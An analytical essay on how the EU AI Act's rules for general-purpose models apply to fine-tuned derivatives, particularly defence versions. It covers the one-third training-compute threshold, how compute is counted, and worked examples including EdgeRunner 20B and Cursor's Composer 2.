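# Defence fine-tunes of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act's rule on downstream modifiers

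## How the AI Act treats general-purpose models and their fine-tuning

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products. Companies that provide these models must document them, and those that provide the most capable ones must also look for and reduce the risks the models pose to society.

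After a company releases a general-purpose model, other companies often train it further. A software firm or an arms manufacturer, for example, can train it on maintenance manuals, intelligence reports or military doctrine. The result is a defence derivative, a version of a general-purpose model modified for military or defence use. If the firm is distinct from the original provider and does not act on the provider's behalf, it is a downstream modifier. Whether it takes on duties of its own depends largely on a test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines").

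### From training run to product

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pre-training sets their values. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. The European Commission describes this large training run as the foundational one, which builds the model's general capabilities and may be followed by fine-tuning for specialisation.

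Fine-tuning is more training of a model that already has those capabilities, usually on a far smaller and more selective set of examples. A modifier might supply several thousand well-written threat assessments, and the same nudging of weights makes the model's output resemble them. Reinforcement learning uses scores where ordinary fine-tuning uses examples: the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned high grades. That suits work in which a good result is easier to recognise than to write out in advance, such as planning a route in a simulator. It can also consume a great deal of computation, because the model has to produce many attempts for each lesson. Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists reinforcement learning among the usual ways of training general-purpose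 models. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties themselves.)

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems built from them. Under Article 3(63), an AI model is general-purpose if it shows significant generality, does many different kinds of task competently, and is suitable for other companies to build into their own systems. Before anyone can use a model, someone has to add an interface, connections to data and usually some filters. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Recital 97 states that models are essential components of systems but are not systems on their own. A program that drafts orders for a headquarters is therefore a system, but the rules for models continue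 to apply to the language model inside it.

The distinction between models and systems determines who supervises them. The Commission alone, acting through its AI Office, enforces the duties on model providers, while national authorities supervise most systems. The distinction also matters for defence because the military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and does not mention models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows this exclusion unchanged.

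### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, subject to an exemption for some open-source releases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines lists the duties in plain language:

- technical documentation, covering such things as the model's architecture, training, testing and energy use, which the AI Office can request;
- separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
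- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have reserved their rights;
- a public summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider established outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from this requirement and from both kinds of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

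Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that use the model. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

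These duties continue after release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to continue while the model is available and in use, and it expects risk assessment throughout. Article 53 mostly requires providers to keep and publish records, while Article 55 requires them to judge what a model could do in the world. For a model adapted to military work, that judgement is much harder to provide than the records.

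### The two compute markers

Two numbers sort models into these tiers. Both count floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training.

The lower marker is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. In Section 2.1 of the Guidelines, the Commission treats a model above it as a general-purpose model if the model can also generate language, as text (including code) or audio (including speech), or can turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute, and recital 98 associates models of that size with significant generality. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the quantity of training data in one number that a company can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, so a model's actual generality prevails where the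 two conflict. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, which is above the marker but falls outside the definition if transcription is all it can do well. Exceptionally, a model below the marker may show the required range, and it is then a general-purpose model.

The upper marker, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher and is set in Article 51(2) of the Act itself, while the lower marker appears only in the Commission's guidance. A model above the upper marker is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model with such capabilities is a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can be well before training ends.

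A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model made safer by mitigations still poses the risks that the mitigations address. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

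### When a modifier becomes a provider

All these duties fall on "the provider", but the Act does not make clear who that is for a fine-tuned model. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", and a new model would presumably need its own provider. Yet no article specifies when fine-tuning produces a new model or makes the modifier its provider, and the European Commission acknowledges this gap in Section 3.2 of the Guidelines.

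If every fine-tune created a new provider, a small firm that adapted a model to its own paperwork could have to give the AI Office a technical file, but if none did, a company could retrain a model almost from scratch without documenting the changes. The Commission looked for a middle course in ordinary product law. Its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, allows a product to count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

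A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The criterion for becoming a provider is a significant change to the model, and the Commission uses the one-third threshold as an indicator of such a change. The *General FAQ* omits this distinction and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. The Guidelines are fuller and more careful, and they call for case-by-case assessment, so treating the threshold as an indicator seems the better reading. A company well under the threshold can expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but this is not guaranteed.

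A modifier above the threshold has duties under Article 53 only for the modification itself, covering what it changed and what new data it used. But if the parent was a model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55. In 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the threshold and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

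The rule on downstream modifiers does not apply when the original provider does the extra training itself or has someone do it on its behalf. The Commission then treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle.

### Legal status, versions and dates

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the Guidelines. Under Section 6, the Commission may amend or withdraw them after a review that considers experience, technology, markets and court rulings. The one-third threshold could therefore change without any change to the Act.

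It is not entirely clear which version of the guidelines is in force. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. It offers the text in all 24 official languages, along with an English-only Communication approving the content of the *draft* Guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, gives the date as 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, and there are also reports of a formal adoption in November 2025. The Commission may have approved a draft in July 2025 and formally adopted the translated text later, but the download page does not record a later adoption.

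The supposed April text and the July 2025 document appear to be the same in substance. Mayer Brown's summary of the April text has the same 10^23 marker, open-source exemption and compliance dates as the July document. The European Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, likewise confines the duties to those who make significant modifications. The July text refers to the one-third test as paragraph 60 but prints it as paragraph 63, and its other cross-references are also off by up to three paragraphs, so it is safer to cite by section number.

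The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require mitigation or a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

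The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the timetable above or Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set their providers' duties. Two other changes do matter for these models. First, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the Union by approving it in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice remains a voluntary way of showing compliance. Second, the AI Office gained exclusive supervision, with exceptions, of systems built on a general-purpose model when the model and system come from companies in the same group.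 Previously, both had to come from the same provider. Section 5 of the July 2025 Guidelines describes the older law on both points.

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines deals expressly with a general-purpose model fine-tuned for defence. The most relevant passage is in Section 3.2, where the Commission explains that it makes large-scale modifiers responsible for systemic risk because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications of that size will change the risk. The Commission does not explain what follows when a modification is smaller, or when the original provider could foresee it. That leaves two questions to answer by inference: whether a derivative made and supplied only for defence escapes the duties on systemic risk, and whether the original provider must assess military fine-tuning that it can foresee.

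## Measuring a fine-tune against the one-third threshold

Whether the maker of a defence derivative becomes a provider depends first on the compute used for the modification divided by the compute used for the original model. The difficult part is deciding what to count in each figure, and sometimes the modifier does not know the original model's compute at all.

The annex to the Guidelines sets out the rules for counting compute, which seem stable across the versions of the text. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations* (2025), an Italian academic site's summary of the text adopted in November 2025, has the same one-third threshold, fallback values and formula for dense models as the July document.

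### The two formulas

The European Commission lets a company choose its own method of estimation and describes two that are in wide use. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a model on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation. In its worked example, the Commission takes the peak of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second, which puts this run at about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the input most open to judgement. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and a contractor who did the same would report 25% more compute for the same run.

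The other method starts from the model. Training is a long series of passes: a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Compute is the number of full passes times the operations in each. For large dense transformers, the standard kind of language model in which every parameter works on every token (a word or piece of a word), this reduces to

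C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token on the way forward and four on the way back. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated data counts every time the model sees it: another example has 61 billion tokens and 164 passes over them, and the Commission enters this as about 10 trillion.

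For a full fine-tune, which updates all the weights, the second formula reduces the one-third test to the ratio of new training tokens to original ones. The modified model has the same number of parameters as the original, so 6 × P appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If the original provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier reaches the threshold at about 5 trillion more, whatever the model's size. The European Commission chose a relative threshold so that the same amount of new data would count equally for a small model and a large one.

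The shortcut overstates the compute for methods that train only a small set of added weights, because they skip part of the backward pass and so use less compute per token. Many recent models are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small fraction of their parameters. Putting the total parameter count into the formula overstates their compute, sometimes thirtyfold, so the formula should use the count of active parameters. That count cancels out of the ratio as it does for a dense model, provided the modifier doesn't change the architecture.

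### What goes into the count

The European Commission defines "training compute" in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

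The cumulative count includes the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Rejected samples count too: if a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, all 100 go in. It also includes the compute behind any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or used as a starting point. (This last rule can only sensibly apply to a model's total. Every fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, and if those counted as part of the modification, every fine-tune would be over the line.)

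A developer may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic runs;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something;
- the training of parent models used in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another's outputs;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning;
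- recalculation done only to save memory.

In distillation, the compute used to train the parent model does not count towards the threshold. But if the parent generates a private dataset for training the new model, the compute used to generate it seems to count under the synthetic-data rule.

Neither side of the one-third comparison includes inference compute, which is spent when people use the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the Act's compute threshold does not address inference. It lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference. Under the rule on existing weights, the cumulative total includes some of this compute, but none of the compute used at inference.

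The difference between the two definitions matters most for reinforcement learning, because the model must generate attempts before it can be trained on them. For example, a dense model with 20 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, might generate 12 trillion tokens of attempts at planning problems, and the modifier might then train it on the best 3 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. The additional training therefore takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 20% of the original training compute. Generating the attempts takes another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the narrow definition excludes.

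If a modifier applies the same recipe to a model ten times the size, every compute figure is ten times larger. The original training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is presumed to be one with systemic risk and the cumulative definition applies. Under that definition the attempts also count, which brings the modification to 47% of the original compute. The modifier therefore crosses the one-third threshold, even though the same recipe leaves the smaller model's modifier well below it.

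The narrow count seems to exclude the attempts, but this is an inference, because the annex has no rule specifically for reinforcement learning. The Commission deals with generated data only under the cumulative heading, and the word "directly" would add little if it covered everything that leads to an update. One could still argue that attempts contribute directly to the updates calculated from them, so a modifier whose two totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold should not rely too heavily on the narrow reading.

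### When the original model's compute is unknown

Developers of closed models often do not publish how much compute they used for training. The European Commission provides substitute limits, but only for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure and also cannot estimate it. If the developer of a dense model has published the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute by multiplying the two numbers, so the substitutes do not apply.

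For an original model with systemic risk, the substitute limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22.

| Original model's actual compute (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if it is neither known nor estimable | How much stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 times |
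| 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 times |

The substitutes are based on the least compute that a model of the original's class would normally have, so they are nearly always stricter than the real limit. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk although it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. If that model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who didn't know the figure would get twice the real limit. The substitutes also produce an odd jump in the middle of the table. A firm that modifies a model of unknown compute just under 10^25 FLOP gets a limit a hundred times lower than a firm that modifies one just above, though the Act treats the second model as more dangerous.

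The contractor's run on 512 chips uses 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the contractor knows that the original model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its run is about a tenth of that figure and falls below the one-third threshold. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the same run is about sixteen times the limit that then applies, and it exceeded that limit before the end of the second day. A firm about to fine-tune a closed model therefore has good reason to ask for the original training compute before signing.

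The fixed limits are left over from an earlier approach. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes the 2025 consultation draft as setting a single limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. The final text makes the test relative and keeps a fixed number, ten times higher, only as a fallback for ordinary models. The fallback for models with systemic risk could still change, because the Commission ties it to the current systemic-risk threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged an update to that threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

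### A military fine-tune: EdgeRunner 20B

Published figures for military fine-tunes are scarce. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, attribute this to restrictions on defence work, but they describe their own model in enough detail to allow an estimate. Their company, EdgeRunner AI, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, to answer military questions on laptops and other devices with no network connection.

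The training data consisted of 1.6 million question-and-answer records built from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers from sections of it, and a third passed, repaired or discarded the results. The team then tested the model on four sets of questions that it keeps secret:

- combat arms, 180 questions, mostly on infantry;
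- combat medicine, 446 questions;
- cyber operations, 142 questions written from scratch by a former US Army specialist;
- general military knowledge, 5,000 questions.

Three US Army officers vetted every set except the cyber questions. Another language model graded the answers.

FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two. In the other seven, the difference was not statistically significant. One of these was the cyber questions at medium effort, where EdgeRunner's error was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but with only 142 questions the standard error was 56 points. On six public benchmarks of general ability, the fine-tuned model was significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b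 in one comparison out of eighteen, so the training did not noticeably reduce its general ability. The published tables do not include gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military questions, so it is hard to say how much of the parity with GPT-5 came from the fine-tuning.

The paper gives neither the number of training tokens nor the compute. An upper bound on both is possible with four assumptions, each of which pushes the answer up or leaves it where it is:

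- every record fills a whole training sequence of 4,096 tokens, although the sample questions and answers are far shorter;
- the final run made ten passes over the data, as the paper states;
- the run updated all the weights;
- all 20 billion parameters worked on every token, although gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of them.

This gives about 66 billion tokens (1.6 million × 4,096 × 10) and about 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 20 billion × 66 billion).

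FitzGerald and colleagues do not report how much compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b, but the missing figure makes little difference. Even the fallback limit for an ordinary general-purpose model, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is four times the upper bound on the fine-tune's compute. In tokens, the modification would reach one third only if OpenAI had trained the original on fewer than 200 billion, and every language model for which the European Commission gives a token count in its annex was trained on at least 3.3 trillion. If gpt-oss-20b was trained on 15 trillion, the ratio is at most 0.4%. With a more realistic 300 tokens per record, it falls to about 0.03%, roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

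The estimate leaves out two items. The first is the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which would count under the cumulative definition because the data is private. If we guess that a dense 70-billion-parameter model processed 20 billion tokens to produce it, that adds 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the total is still only a third of the fallback limit. The second is the team's more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, most of them with a single pass over the data. These look like exploratory research, which doesn't count. If they did count, the upper bound would no longer show that the total is below the fallback limit, though the realistic estimate still would.

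Under the consultation draft, which set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whether this fine-tune exceeded the limit would have depended on the length of the records. Under the final text, a fine-tune like this one falls far below the one-third threshold, because teaching an existing model the contents of a military library takes little compute. FitzGerald and colleagues write that they are experimenting with the two methods that could change this result, pre-training on a large military corpus and reinforcement learning.

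### Estimates close to the line

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A 30% error would not change the result for EdgeRunner 20B, but it could for a fine-tune close to the threshold, because the test divides one estimate by another and both can be wrong.

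Suppose a modifier estimates the original model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its own at 2.7 × 10^24, a ratio of 30%. If the first figure is 30% too low and the second 30% too high, the true ratio is 16%. If the errors run the other way, it is 56%. With errors of up to 30% in each figure, the true ratio can differ from the estimate by a factor of 1.3/0.7, or nearly 1.9, in either direction. A modifier can therefore be sure of being under a third only if its estimate is below about 18%, and sure of being over only if it is above about 62%. Between those figures, two careful firms could assess the same run and reach opposite conclusions.

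The range is this wide only when the errors are independent. When a modifier uses the token ratio for a full fine-tune, the same approximations apply to the compute for both the fine-tune and the original model, so they cancel. The remaining uncertainty is in the token counts, which developers usually know well. Where the original provider has disclosed its token count, comparing tokens is therefore safer than dividing a hardware estimate of the fine-tune's compute by someone else's published total for the original model.

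The Commission does not specify what happens when an honest estimate puts a fine-tune on the wrong side of the threshold. Since the Commission allows the margin, it would be strange to punish a documented estimate that stayed within it. Outsiders could rarely detect a false estimate anyway. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regimes based on compute thresholds have no independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all the relevant runs. The AI Office can demand the records, but it mostly has to rely on what they contain.

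### Totals above 10^25 and chains of modifiers

A fine-tune can stay below the one-third threshold and still take a model's cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk in Article 51(2). For example, if a contractor uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the modification uses 31% of the original compute, so the indicative test does not make the contractor a provider. But the resulting model has a cumulative total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Article 51(2) threshold.

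If the contractor is not a provider, it has nothing to notify. The total does not clearly create obligations for the original provider either, because an independent contractor's training does not count as part of the original model's lifecycle. On this reading, the Act presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk but does not require anyone to assess it.

The other reading relies on the underlying criterion of a significant change, for which the one-third threshold is only an indicator. Moving a model from the ordinary class into the class with systemic risk looks like a significant change in systemic risk almost by definition. The annex supports this reading because its rule on starting weights counts the parent's compute in the new model's total. Article 51(2) is also binding law, unlike the one-third test. This reading seems stronger, but the Commission has not adopted it. A contractor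 in this position would be wise to ask the AI Office before release.

The gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding up to a third more compute can take the total over 10^25. Reinforcement learning widens this range because the attempts the model generates during training count towards the total but, at least on the narrow reading, not towards the one-third threshold when the original is an ordinary model.

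Several modifiers in a row raise a similar problem. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three firms fine-tune it in turn, each using slightly less than a third of the total compute already used for the version it received. The total is about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP after the second firm and about 1.2 × 10^25 after the third. That is more than twice the original, yet each firm can show that it stayed below the threshold.

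"Original model" has no defined meaning in a chain of modifications. It could be the model at the start of the chain or the one each firm received. The third firm becomes a provider if its contribution is measured against the starting model, where it is 59%, but not if it is measured against the model it received. The second reading fits the purpose of the test better, because it measures how much the firm itself changed the model, but it also lets the total grow without limit.

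The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Guidelines do not specify whether the compute from a single firm's repeated changes should be added together. It advises modifiers to keep a running total, since the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's lifecycle and the Act measures compute cumulatively. The advice is sound, because if each round counted separately, a firm could escape the threshold by dividing one training run into four. Adding together the compute of unrelated firms is harder to justify, because a firm at the end of the chain has no control over how much compute the others used and may not know the amount. A defence ministry that passes one model through several contractors falls between these two cases, and would need to know who acted on whose behalf.

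### Composer 2 and the claim that few modifications qualify

The European Commission wrote that few modifications might meet the criterion. Eight months later, a prominent commercial product appears to have exceeded the threshold about ninefold.

The product is Composer 2, a programming model from the US company Cursor. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large body of data that was mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2 on Cursor's own benchmark, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench.

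The compute figure comes from Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor. Digital Applied (2026), a technology site, quotes his post of 20 March 2026, in which he said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base model and the rest came from Cursor's training. Cursor's modification therefore used roughly three times as much compute as the original model. Synopticon (2026), a market-research site, notes that Cursor's phrase "4× scale-up" could also mean that Cursor added four times the base model's compute, which would make the ratio four. Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is consistent with either ratio. In it, Moonshot congratulates Cursor on its continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training".

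A remark on social media is not an estimate under the annex, and Robinson may have included the compute used to generate attempts, which Cursor ran on separate inference clusters. That compute probably does not count if the original model has no systemic risk. But if Cursor used three times the original compute, it crosses the threshold as long as more than a ninth of that went into updating weights. Even if all of its training had been reinforcement learning, with one training pass for every token generated, about three quarters would have gone into updating weights. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Composer 2 is over the one-third threshold.

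Composer 2's total is less certain. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and Synopticon reports that Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 9.4 × 10^25, which is far too high because the formula assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter for each token. If 2.9 × 10^24 is a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is about 1.2 × 10^25. This is above the threshold for systemic risk, but an error of 30% could put the true figure below it. If K2.5 also builds on the training of its predecessor, K2, the total is about twice as high and well above the threshold.

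Cursor went further with its next version, Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own training, and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* splits the remainder equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5. Moonshot made both Kimi models, so if one was developed from the other, they belong to a single lifecycle, and Cursor's training used between five and six times their combined compute. If only K2.5 is counted, Cursor used about eleven times the original compute.

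Two versions of one product do not refute the word "few", but they suggest that the number of modifiers that cross the threshold depends more on the training method than on how many firms fine-tune models. EdgeRunner AI added knowledge from documents and used well under 1% of the original compute on any plausible assumption. Cursor wanted a model that could carry out long tasks by itself, and used several times the original compute to train it. A defence contractor that wants a model with better reference knowledge resembles EdgeRunner AI, while one that trains an agent to plan operations in a simulator, at comparable scale and on a freely available base model, resembles Cursor.

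The regulator may also have trouble noticing that a model is built on another company's. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, and the connection came out only because a developer spotted the name in an internal identifier. Programmers could look for such clues because Composer 2 was on public sale, but they would not have access to a model supplied to a single ministry.

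## Whether training compute is a good measure of changed risk

Under the Commission's criterion, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The ratio of fine-tuning compute to original compute measures effort, so it is only indirect evidence of such a change. A high ratio is decent evidence, because more effort tends to produce a larger change. Cursor, for example, used several times the compute behind Kimi K2.5 and got a much better programming model. A low ratio is only weak evidence that nothing important has changed, because a modifier can alter which requests a model refuses, or how well it does one dangerous task, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Most defence fine-tunes probably have a low ratio.

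### Indicator or rule

The European Commission treats the one-third threshold as an indicator in the Guidelines but as the rule in its FAQ, although the FAQ also contains the sentence about case-by-case assessment. In the same FAQ, the Commission warns that the 10^23 marker is "not an absolute rule" and has exceptions in both directions, but it gives no such warning about the one-third threshold.

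The Guidelines have the same gap. Section 3.2 has no exception for modifications like the express one in Section 2.1 for models whose generality doesn't match their compute. Despite this omission, the Commission probably didn't intend the one-third threshold to be firm, because it calls both thresholds "indicative", and the exceptions in Section 2.1 seem only to spell out what that word means. The sentence about significant change would also have no purpose if compute alone decided the matter.

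Two footnotes list the only events that currently trigger the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk: the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or the model results from a modification that passes the threshold for modifiers. Suppose a contractor uses 1% of the original compute to make a model with systemic risk far more dangerous, and the Commission treats the contractor as a provider because the change is significant. Section 3.2.2 requires the contractor to notify, but the footnotes list no event that would trigger the duty, apparently because the drafters didn't consider such a case.

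*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, treats significance as a case-by-case matter but generally presumes it above the one-third compute threshold. That seems right, and it leaves the qualitative test available below the threshold, so a small fine-tune can in principle make its author a provider. In practice, the Commission would have to prove the change by testing the model rather than relying on the compute figure, and the modifier could point to reassurance in an FAQ.

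### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission chose compute mainly because companies can estimate it easily, and considers it the most suitable measure for now. It is looking for alternatives that smaller companies could apply just as easily, and it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

A relative threshold treats small and large models alike. Under a fixed limit, a firm could retrain a small model almost completely without exceeding the limit, but might exceed it by lightly fine-tuning a very large one.

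The Commission gives three reasons for expecting that a modification above the one-third compute threshold deserves regulation. First, the model's properties will have changed enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it. Second, the modifier will have used enough data to make the copyright policy and the training summary worthwhile. Third, if the original was a model with systemic risk, that risk will have changed in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

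Compute suits the duties in Article 53 well. For a full fine-tune, the compute ratio is a ratio of token counts, so it directly measures how much new material there is to document. Compute is much less closely linked to the duties in Article 55, because the risk might stay the same after training on a lot of new data or change after training on a little. Section 3.2 cites no experiment linking a third of the compute, or any other share, to a change in systemic risk.

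Another drawback of a relative threshold is that it allows modifiers to add the most compute to the most capable models. If the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier can add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and remain under a third. A model trained from scratch with only that added amount would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, had a different scheme.

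| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's compute |
| Limit for modifying a model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's compute |
| Modification that takes an ordinary model's total past 10^25 | Modifier presumed to be provider of a model with systemic risk, if it knew or should have known the original's compute | No specific rule |
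| Effect of passing the limit | Modifier presumed to be a provider | "Indicative criterion" |
| Large modification by the original provider | Could create a distinct model | Same model, later in its lifecycle |

The new limits are looser in almost every case. For an ordinary model above the 10^23 marker, the limit rose at least tenfold, and for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP it rose about fivefold. The switch from "presumed" to "indicative" is the only change that could work against modifiers, because an indicative limit leaves more room to depart from the number in either direction.

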